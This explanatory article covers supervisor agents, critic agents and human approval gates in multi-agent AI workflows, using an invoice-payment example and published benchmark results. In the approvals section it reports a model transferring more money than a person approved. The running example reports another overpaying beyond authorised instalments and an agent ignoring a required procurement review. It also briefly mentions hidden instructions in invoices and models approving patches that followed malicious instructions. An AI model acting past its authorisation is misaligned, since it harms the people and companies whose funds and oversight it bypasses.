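# Supervisor agents, critic agents and human approval in multi-agent AI workflows

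## What are supervisor agents, critic agents and human approval gates?

A multi-agent AI workflow divides a task among several AI agents, each with its own instructions. Companies build them to write software, answer customers and process accounts. A *worker agent* does part of the task, such as writing code or drafting a payment. Language models make mistakes, so many designs add checks. A *supervisor agent* divides the task, assigns the parts to workers, and accepts, rejects or combines their results. A *critic agent* examines another agent's output or action and returns a verdict or findings, without doing the task itself. An *approval gate* is a point where the workflow stops until a person says yes or no.

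### Models, tools and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or move money by itself. An agent is a model with access to tools, which are functions in other software that can, for example, search a database, send an email or run a program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

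The loop starts when the model receives its instructions and a task. The model then writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example to look up order 3318 in the purchasing database. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and writes either another call or a final answer.

The software around the model is the *harness*. It supplies the tools, runs the tool calls and, as *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out, controls when checks interrupt the work. A tool call remains a request until the harness runs it, so the harness can hold the call, show it to a person to check before it runs, and then run it or discard it.

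An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may report in its final message that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A checker that sees only the final message cannot tell whether the reservation exists.

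### The three roles

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) defines a multi-agent system as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. The context is the text available to the model. Two agents can therefore run on the same model but work from different information. Their instructions, tools and context determine which one is a worker and which is a critic.

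Developers also call the supervisor an orchestrator, a lead agent, a coordinator or a manager. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a lead agent that plans the work, may do some of it directly, sends the rest to subagents and combines their results. Passing a task or a result from one agent to another is called a *handoff*. A subagent usually returns a summary of its findings, so the supervisor seldom sees everything the subagent read.

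Critics vary more. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a fresh context, the task description and access to the live workspace, where it could run its own tests but had no permission to change the product. It sent its findings back to the working agent, which made the repairs. *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* (Saboo, 2025), a guide to Google's agent-building toolkit, describes a much simpler critic. One agent writes a database query, a second outputs either "PASS" or the details of the error, and the two repeat this until the query passes. The first agent may never manage the repair, so such a loop needs another way to end. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of rounds and having a fallback, such as *escalation*, which means passing the case to a person. A critic can also report that it could not reach a verdict, which is called an *abstention*. A harness that treats an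 abstention as either a pass or a rejection loses information.

The supervisor and the critic differ mainly in authority. A supervisor decides what happens next, while a critic returns findings and leaves the supervisor or the harness to decide how to respond to them.

One system may include all these roles or combine several in one agent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes a single agent working alone, a maker with a separate checker, and a manager with helpers. The software team in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) has an architect, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The reviewer ends its report by approving the work or demanding a revision. After three rounds without approval, the program returns the last version under the label "Best Attempt (not approved)". A supervisor can also do the critic's job. Anthropic reports that more capable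 lead models are increasingly able to judge their subagents' work without a separate verifier.

### Sequence, supervisor, swarm

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), provides names for three recurring arrangements.

In a *sequence*, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In Saboo's example, one agent turns a PDF into text, the next extracts the data, and a third writes the summary. Because the order is fixed, it is easy to find where an error entered.

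In the *supervisor* arrangement, one agent calls on specialists as it needs them. This central control was the usual choice in practice in 2025. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that the two most common designs in published case studies on one development platform were the orchestrator with workers and the simpler router, which matches each request to a predefined task and passes it to the right worker.

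A *swarm* is a looser group. IMDA uses the term for agents that work at the same time and hand off to one another when needed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for many nearly identical agents that run in parallel before the system aggregates their results. Parallel results can be checked where the system aggregates them, but agents that pass work among themselves, or write to a shared store with no coordinator, have no such point unless the designer adds one. Anthropic advises giving such a group an explicit stopping condition, such as a designated agent that decides when the store contains a sufficient answer.

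Real systems mix these forms. A supervisor may run a short sequence for one part of a job and a group of search agents in parallel for another, and a critic may review the result of either.

### When a check can happen

Work can go through a check before an action, between steps, or at delivery.

Before an action runs, the harness holds the tool call until a person at an approval gate or a *permission classifier*, a model that replaces the person, allows or blocks it. Developers can build the approval gate into the agent's instructions or into the harness. In Saboo's example, a transaction agent is instructed to call an approval tool when the stakes are high, and the tool pauses the workflow until a reviewer answers. This relies on the agent to recognise a high-stakes case. A harness can avoid that reliance by holding every call to the payment tool.

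A check between steps means reviewing one agent's result before another agent builds on it. An agent can check its own work. Zhang and colleagues also tested reminders that prompt a coding agent to check its recent changes while it is still working.

A checker that reviews work at delivery has the whole product and the original task. Zhang and colleagues compared two forms of this check: in one, the harness reopens the work when the agent tries to finish and prompts it to check its own work, and in the other, a separate critic reviews the work before the system accepts it. A clear advantage of checking this late is that the checker can catch errors that span several actions. Rupawalla (2026) gives an example from *Bank-World*, a set of test tasks in two simulated banks, where all four models tested charged a customer twice for the same processing fees in some of their attempts. They credited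 the customer with amounts that already had the fees deducted and then charged the fees separately, which in the common version left the customer $344.20 short. Each action looks reasonable alone, so the error is visible only when the amounts are added up.

Approving an action differs from reviewing a finished product. An approver decides whether a proposed action should happen, and the decision covers only that proposal. In Bank-World, an approval authorises one particular action and amount, and a pending request authorises nothing. In one attempt, Google's Gemini 4 Argon read that its revised request was pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when only $43,650 had been approved. A reviewer has finished work to open, test and send back. That works well for a software patch, which can stay outside the live system while a critic runs the tests, but badly for a bank transfer, because the money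 has already gone by the time there is a finished transfer to review.

Some checks need neither a model nor a person. Macedo arranges them on a ladder of five levels:

1. a deterministic test with a definite result;
2. a rule or constraint on the text;
3. evidence from the field, such as a real customer's response, which is reliable but slow;
4. a model that scores the work against a rubric;
5. a human checkpoint, which Macedo classes as supervision and not as automated verification.

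Comparing an invoice total with the order total is a first-level test. Judging whether a supplier's explanation for a price rise is plausible belongs on the fourth or fifth level. Macedo warns against passing off a model's opinion as a first-level test.

### What an agent may do and what it may decide

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's *agency*, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its *autonomy*, the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user's involvement. An agent that has only a calculator but can run all day without supervision has little agency and much autonomy, while an agent with many powerful tools that asks before using them has the reverse. The two need separate limits because removing a tool reduces risk by limiting agency, while adding an approval gate reduces it by limiting autonomy.

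Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval |
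| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution with the agent, and can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads; may have no direct way to take control |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent fails, lacks credentials or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

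IMDA adapts this into four levels, from "agent proposes, human operates", where a person approves every action, to "agent operates, human observes", where people audit actions afterwards, if at all. Approval gates therefore appear at several levels, which differ in how many actions need approval.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A strong agent can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is narrow enough. Their "user" can also be another agent, so a supervisor agent may act as approver for its workers while a person only observes the supervisor. In such a system, a log entry marked "approved" doesn't necessarily mean that a person saw the action.

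### The running example: paying suppliers

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through a group of agents. A supervisor agent receives each invoice and assigns the work. Worker agents carry out six steps, a critic agent can examine their results, and a member of the finance staff answers requests at any approval gate. This division of labour is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, proposing payments and executing them.

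| Step | What can go wrong | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Wrong amount, currency or account number; hidden text in the file that tries to instruct the agent | Yes, by reading it again |
| 2. Match it to an order | A false match; a missed discrepancy or review requirement | Yes, until a payment relies on it |
| 3. Change stored bank details | A typing error, or an account that belongs to a fraudster | The record, yes; payments already sent to that account, no |
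| 4. Draft the payment | Wrong amount; a second draft for the same invoice | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| 5. Execute the payment | Payment before approval, or payment twice | Not alone; it needs the help of the bank or the recipient |
| 6. Email the supplier | A false statement, confidential details, the wrong address | No; it can only send a correction |

Step 3 happens only when an invoice or a message gives a new account number.

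Step 2 is harder than it looks. Accountants use a three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, which records what arrived. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, a correction for rejected goods arrives while the agent is working, and an invoice that used to match no longer does. *TRACE* (2026) describes a different failure. Current policy required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000, but an agent handling a $45,000 invoice was following an outdated written procedure. The supplier's record was flagged for procurement review, and the order showed procurement approval as pending. The agent ignored the flag, found that the amounts agreed, and declared the match satisfied. A critic using the same outdated procedure would probably have agreed.

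The draft in step 4 can contain a wrong amount even when the supplier is right and the debt is genuine. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly paid two suppliers their full remaining balances, $19,200 and $13,600, when the authorised instalments were $6,720 and $4,760. If the agent had stopped at a draft, comparing it with the authorisation would have revealed the excess, and deleting the draft would have been enough to correct it.

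At step 5 the agent may also misjudge what has already happened. In one variant of the *AGIBenchmark* task, the tool returns only "submitted" when the agent first posts an invoice, and the true status appears in the ledger. If the payment tool behaved the same way, the agent might mistake the reply for a failure and pay again, or mistake it for success and email the supplier about a payment that never went through.

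The company can undo step 3 with a single edit, restoring the old account number, if someone notices before a payment goes out. After that, the edit won't recover the money already sent, and payments for the supplier's later invoices will go to the same account until someone corrects the record.

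## Does a supervisor agent stop errors from spreading?

A supervisor agent can stop an error if it checks the result containing the error and has enough information to recognise it. It also adds errors of its own when it rewrites the task for its workers and their answers for the user. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that systems with a supervisor did about as well on average as a single agent, with a large gain on one kind of task and large losses on others.

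### Where errors enter the supervisor's cycle

A supervisor's cycle has six steps, and errors can enter at every one.

Some tasks do not divide well. In PlanCraft, a test based on the game Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material into place and crafting the item. A supervised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary.

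A supervisor can introduce an error when it assigns work. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on simple factual questions, such as the publication years of five books. Each model worked either as a single agent with web search or as a supervisor that sent questions to workers. Each worker started with a fresh context, so it had only what the supervisor wrote. One supervisor assumed that the book *The Calamity Club* was a film and told its worker to find the release year. A worker can follow such an assignment perfectly and still return the wrong answer. In the invoice system, a supervisor might write "pay the balance" when the company has authorised only one instalment, and the worker that drafts the payment could not detect the mistake.

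The workers in that experiment returned only their final answers to the supervisor. One worker could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated readers. The worker did not report this, so the supervisor kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Instructing workers to report such failures helped only to a limited extent.

Passing on more of a worker's reasoning can also spread its mistakes. In *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one agent could revise its answer after reading a message from another. With a small model on medical exam questions, an agent that started wrong corrected itself 80% of the time after reading a correct peer's full reasoning, against 39% after seeing only the peer's answer. But an agent that started right kept its answer only 42% of the time after reading a mistaken peer's full reasoning, against 80% after seeing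 only the answer. These agents were peers, but a supervisor that reads a worker's persuasive but mistaken explanation faces the same risk.

A supervisor may accept a result without reading it. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out that the software coordinating coding agents typically confirms that an agent followed the protocol and reported that it was finished, which does not show that the output is correct. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in a forecasting pipeline, where later stages committed to a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had supplied any substantive evidence.

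A supervisor can also reject correct work. In one trace from Stojanovska and colleagues, a worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The supervisor recalled the year as 2022 and concluded that the worker was wrong.

Reassigning a task helps if something changes between attempts, but supervisors often sent a rephrased version of the same query. Retrying is also dangerous when repeating an action repeats its effect, as with a payment. *Agent Mesh* (2026) reports failures in the mechanisms around delegation, including a gate that blocked correct work. In such a case, the supervisor can keep reassigning the job without getting a result.

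*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as supervisors on 400 problems and used a language model to grade how well they divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. Scores were consistently lowest for combining results, and weaker models did especially badly at it. In the invoice system, a supervisor could receive the result "matched" with a note that procurement must review the order, and pass on the result without the note.

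### What the 260 configurations show

Kim and colleagues first published their comparison in December 2025 and later revised it. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. They kept the prompts, the tools and the computing budget the same and compared five architectures:

- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them;
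- central coordination, in which a supervisor directs three workers over up to five rounds;
- decentralised agents, which debate with one another;
- a hybrid of central coordination and peer communication.

The benefit of a supervisor depended heavily on the task.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with central coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial research and analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
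| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Sequential planning | 56.8% | −50.3% |

On the financial tasks, one worker could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Dividing the work this way raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. The worst result in the study, −70.0%, also came from PlanCraft, but from independent agents with no supervisor. Each crafting step depends on the one before, so there was little work to divide among the agents.

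*Error amplification* compares the errors of a multi-agent system with those of a single agent. Kim and colleagues measure it in two ways, and the results are far apart. The task-level factor is a ratio of failure rates, where P is the share of tasks solved:

A_task = (1 − P_multi) / (1 − P_single)

They put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Based on their average success rates, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a factor of 1.18. Centrally coordinated agents failed 53.7%, a factor of only 1.01. Those averages match the benchmarks in the table if SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are excluded. Over all six benchmarks, the factor for central coordination is about 1.03.

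The trace-level factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the execution traces. With a single agent at 1.0, it is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated agents.

The two measures differ because a coordination failure can waste a lot of work without changing whether the task succeeds. A single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, so the task-level factor could not exceed 1.87 even if a system failed every task. The figure of 17.2 therefore cannot mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 supports a narrower claim, that errors caused much less extra work in the design with a supervisor. It does not isolate the effect of validation, because central coordination also adds planning and repeated rounds.

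There is more direct evidence that checking removes some errors. Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% across the architectures in which agents check one another's work. Agents forgot established information in 8.3% of cases under central coordination, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. Yet overall success hardly changed, perhaps because the effort spent on coordination instead of the task offset the benefit of the supervisor's corrections.

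Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict success from the model, the task and the coordination measures. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains a little over a third of the variation in held-out results. A version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reaches 0.360. The trace-level factor has no significant effect on success after controlling for the other measures (p = 0.658). The regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but in a later test it predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three newer models and was wrong each time. It can therefore serve as a rough guide to design, but it is a poor basis for forecasting how often a particular system will fail.

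### How many errors survive a supervisor

A simple model shows what a supervisor's checks could achieve. Suppose a job has n subtasks and a worker makes an error in each with probability p. The supervisor's *catch rate*, d, is the share of real errors that it stops. An error then occurs and survives in any one subtask with probability p(1 − d), and the subtask ends without one with probability 1 − p(1 − d). If the subtasks are independent, the chance that all n end without a surviving error is that number raised to the power n. So:

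P(at least one error survives) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

The table uses an error probability of 5%. Six subtasks correspond to an invoice that includes a change of bank details.

| Supervisor's catch rate | 6 subtasks | 30 subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no check) | 26.5% | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 53.2% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 26.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.5% | 7.2% |

A catch rate that is high enough for a short job can be too low for a long one. To keep the risk at 5% over 30 subtasks, the supervisor would have to catch about 97% of errors.

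*Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides some possible values for d. Its automated screen detected between 91.33% and 95.33% of errors that the researchers deliberately inserted into agents' work. The risk for six subtasks would be 2.6% at the lower detection rate and 1.4% at the higher one. These figures are probably optimistic, because inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make naturally.

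The formula leaves out the harm that a supervisor does when it rejects sound work. Let f be its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound results that it wrongly stops, and let r be the chance that the replacement is wrong. The probability of an error in each subtask then becomes:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)fr

With p at 5%, d at 0.8, f at 10% and r at 20%, this comes to 2.9% instead of 1%, and the risk over six subtasks rises from 5.9% to 16.2%, which is still below the 26.5% without a supervisor. But if (1 − p)fr is greater than pd, the supervisor makes the results worse. The calculation assumes that someone repairs every error the supervisor catches.

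The weakest assumption is that workers make errors independently. If the first worker misreads an invoice, every later worker starts from the wrong amount, and their error rates rise well above 5%. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of cascade in agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs by the model GPT-OSS-120B contained an average of 5.3 kinds of failure, and a minor mismatch in reasoning could set off a wider breakdown. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 and typically failed at a single point. The pattern within the runs suggests that errors cause one another, though the averages alone do not prove it, because a weaker model would also make more unrelated mistakes.

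The supervisor's misses may also be connected to the workers' mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of errors on average but none when it relies on the same outdated procedure as its workers. The risk for a job under that procedure is 26.5%, far above the average of 5.9%. Li and colleagues caution that agents that answer separately do not necessarily make statistically independent errors. In their experiments, an agent that started wrong rarely recovered when its peer was wrong too. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) allows for correlated errors in a mathematical bound on what redundant checks can achieve.

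Correlation can also lower the figure. If one cause spoils all six subtasks, and the supervisor catches either all of the errors or none, the chance that any survive is only 1%, but a failure then affects the whole job. The formula therefore gives neither a best case nor a worst case. It is most useful for comparing designs, and a company would need catch rates from its own jobs before using it to estimate risk.

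### How many failures MAST traces to verification

Cemri and colleagues developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from more than 1,600 agent traces across seven frameworks. It groups 14 failure modes into system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a breakdown based on MAST, with 44.2% of failures in system design, 32.3% in misalignment between agents and 23.5% in verification. Within the verification group, missing or incomplete checks account for 8.2% of all failures, incorrect checks for 9.1%, and work that stopped too early for the remaining 6.2%.

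The share of failures that a perfect supervisor would prevent could be higher or lower than 23.5%. It could be higher because a vague assignment counts as a different kind of failure, even if a good check would have caught its result. But a better check can also detect an error that nobody is then able to repair, which would make the share lower.

More recent work suggests that verification is still a problem. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult stronger models, found that the two most common errors in failed runs were ignoring another agent's input and verifying incorrectly. On software repair, verification failures were common in every condition tested. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds the category "detection without consequence" for cases where an agent notices a problem but nothing changes. A supervisor that detects a mismatched invoice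 but has no rule for holding the payment would fail in this way.

Cemri and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from outside the model, such as a cleared alert, before treating a job by their fault-diagnosis agents as finished. For a payment, the equivalent is an entry in the bank's ledger. Later sections cover whether a separate critic finds more errors than an agent checking itself, and how automated checks can work at handoffs.

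### What supervision costs

Wang and colleagues tested three multi-agent frameworks on mathematics and programming problems and found that choosing the next agent and reviewing the work took 31.7% to 43.5% of all language-model tokens. Their own system has a small model make these decisions and calls a full language model only when the small one flags a result. It used 12.7% to 54.6% fewer tokens than one of the three frameworks, and its accuracy was within 1.34 percentage points of that framework's. However, if the small model wrongly accepts a result, the full model does not check it at that point.

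Kim and colleagues found that central coordination took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. They also report that the single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token. That ratio is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets and nearly equal success rates, so the turn counts are the safer measure.

Spending more does not reliably improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that more expensive runs generally gave better results on mathematics and on downloading batches of files, but not necessarily on five of their other tasks, including web search and finding the cause of a fault.

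### When a single agent does better

A single agent has an advantage when the task is a chain of dependent steps and all the relevant information fits comfortably in its context. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the message that one agent writes from that context for another. Since M comes entirely from C, it cannot contain more information about the answer:

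I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here, I is how much information one thing provides about another. An agent that made perfect use of the full context would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the message.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, and gave both designs the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, where neither design had enough tokens to reason usefully.

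The argument has two limits. Real models use long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, so a well-organised team can outperform a single agent that is handling its context poorly. The inequality also no longer applies if a worker searches a database that the first agent has not seen, because the worker's message then contains new information.

Stojanovska and colleagues found that access to new information alone did not keep supervised systems as accurate as single agents. On facts from before the models' training data ended, single agents and supervisors that had to delegate both averaged 77% accuracy. On later facts, the single agents scored 75% and the supervisors 66%, even though every worker had its own allowance of searches. GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth figures fell from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate. This matters for the invoice system because the amounts, orders and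 account numbers on a new invoice are also facts that no model learned in training.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In the two benchmarks they added later, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted the rule. However, the regression term behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for correlation between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105), which weakens the support for the rule. The main comparison also used only models from 2025 or earlier. If the rule holds, supervisors will improve accuracy on fewer tasks as models get stronger.

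Paying one invoice is more like the planning task than the financial research, because each step depends on the one before. An agent has to read the invoice before matching it, and match it before paying it. With a month's invoices, separate worker agents can process them in parallel. For a single invoice, the better reason to use several agents is to control permissions, since the company can let one agent draft payments and allow only another to execute them.

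## Does a separate critic find more than an agent checking its own work?

A separate critic usually finds more than an agent checking its own work, and the evidence is strongest for critics that start with a fresh context and test the work themselves. In experiments published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that a separate critic raised coding agents' average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and by 3.9 to 6.6 on another. Having the agents recheck their own finished work mostly brought smaller gains, and the most effective methods of rechecking cost more than a critic.

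### From self-correction to trained critics

Two methods from 2023 had models improve their own work. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, then repeats the cycle. According to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a Reflexion agent that fails a task writes a reflection on the failure, stores it and uses it in later attempts.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that gains from self-correction disappeared without outside help. The Reflexion experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without it, the score fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction, and GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. Huang and colleagues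 traced a reported gain from Self-Refine to a poor first prompt. When they put the full instructions in that prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first answer and 75.1% after correcting itself.

OpenAI instead trained a separate critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so the researchers could check whether a critique found a known bug. The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each example. On errors a model had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

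Researchers have since found that self-correction can work when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic problems in which a model can check a proposed solution against the stated conditions. Self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors, and each model turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but spoiled 13.25%, so its accuracy fell slightly. In the invoice system, a worker could probably recheck its own addition, but it would be less reliable at rechecking its judgment of a supplier's explanation for a price rise.

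### Why an agent is lenient with its own work

A model tends to judge an action more favorably when the action appears in the conversation as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. Each model rated code and other actions it had just produced, and also rated the same ones in a new conversation where the user supplied them.

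When the model rated patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 0.99 chance of outscoring a failing one. That chance fell to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response, mainly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect, and extra reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. The harness can avoid the problem by opening a new conversation for the check, even with the same model.

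However, a new conversation may not help much on its own. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that was not significant. Reviewing a second time in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7%. Song excluded one batch of results because its records could not be verified. Including it would have made the advantage of a new conversation over a single review in the original one significant.

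An agent that misunderstands its task can also build the same mistake into its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents whose programs passed the agents' own checks but failed independent grading. An agent that wrongly believes an invoice total excludes tax may leave tax out of both the program and the test, and the test will pass.

### Seventeen ways to check coding work

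Zhang and colleagues compared 17 designs, which they group into four layers:

- **Initial instructions** tell the worker at the start to run what it makes and inspect the result.
- **Reminders** to check recent changes arrive during the work, either at intervals or after each edit.
- **Completion gates** reopen finished work. Some ask the worker to inspect or test its changes, and others announce that verification has failed, whether or not anything is wrong.
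- **Independent review** gives the work to a separate critic. If the critic objects, the worker makes repairs, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

Seven models from five developers served as workers. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, an inexpensive model from Alibaba. The workers were given 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts planned for each. A third test, VisualBench, had 18 tasks, such as building a game or a spreadsheet. Human raters compared the results with and without a check, without knowing which was which. Their *net preference* is the percentage of comparisons that the checked version won minus the percentage it lost.

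| Layer | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Cost relative to no added check | SWE-bench Verified: gain in points | Cost relative to no added check | VisualBench: net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 | −3.2 |
| Reminders (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 | −3.2 |
| Completion gates (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 for gates that reject | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 for gates that reject | +2.7 |
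| Independent review (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 | +13.2 to +23.8 |

Independent review was the only layer in which every design had a positive average on all three tests. The costs include the critic's work and the repairs that followed.

The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Each coding average covers seven models, but all seven worked on the same set of about 30 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could change the order of the designs. The researchers chose tasks partly because they left room for improvement, and a more ordinary workload might benefit less. The design that gained 5.9 points started from a baseline of 56.8%, while the others started from 55.1%.

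The VisualBench averages depend heavily on one model. Raters preferred Qwen3.8-Max's reviewed work by margins of 71 to 92 points. Without that model, the average preference for the four review designs falls from 13–24 points to about 4–13, much closer to the results for the other layers.

### Checks that made models worse

A design that raised success on average could still lower it for a particular model. One gate that prompted workers to run and check their work raised Qwen3.8-Max's success on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 points but lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Across both coding benchmarks, completion gates lowered success in 27 of 112 combinations of model and design, compared with 5 of 56 for independent review. The review design with the best average on Terminal-Bench accounted for two of those five drops, lowering success on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4 points for GLM-5.2 and 2.3 for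 DeepSeek V4-Flash.

One reason is that a check can break work that was already correct. Kimi-K2.7-Code was given a task to set up a code repository that publishes web pages. When asked to recheck its work, it published test content, left it in place and failed the task. It had passed the same task without that request.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured this kind of harm directly. They replayed agents' runs, inserted advice at each step before the last and let the agents continue, producing about 82,000 continuations. The advice included critic feedback and the agent's own reflections. On a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, advice at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded lowered the success rate whatever its source, critics included. The average drop was as much as 14 points for one agent and 32 for the other.

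As with a supervisor, a check helps only if it repairs more wrong results than it spoils right ones, which gets harder as the worker improves. At 55% success, about the baseline on Terminal-Bench, the check must repair wrong results at more than about 1.2 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% success, it must repair them at more than 19 times that rate, because there are 19 right results for every wrong one. A company whose agents already handle 95% of invoices correctly therefore needs a check that very rarely spoils good work. A critic has an advantage because it returns work only when it objects, whereas a completion gate reopens every finished job.

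### Two errors that a critic's test exposed

In two of the cases Zhang and colleagues describe, the worker's own tests passed, but the critic found an input on which the work failed.

MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that would find dates in log lines containing an IP address. Without a critic, it passed all 39 of its own tests but failed the grading. Its pattern worked only when the address came before the date, although the task did not specify an order. In the run with a critic, the critic tested a line with the date first, and the pattern found nothing. MiniMax-M2.5's first fix failed in the same way, but the model kept debugging until the pattern worked, and it passed the grading.

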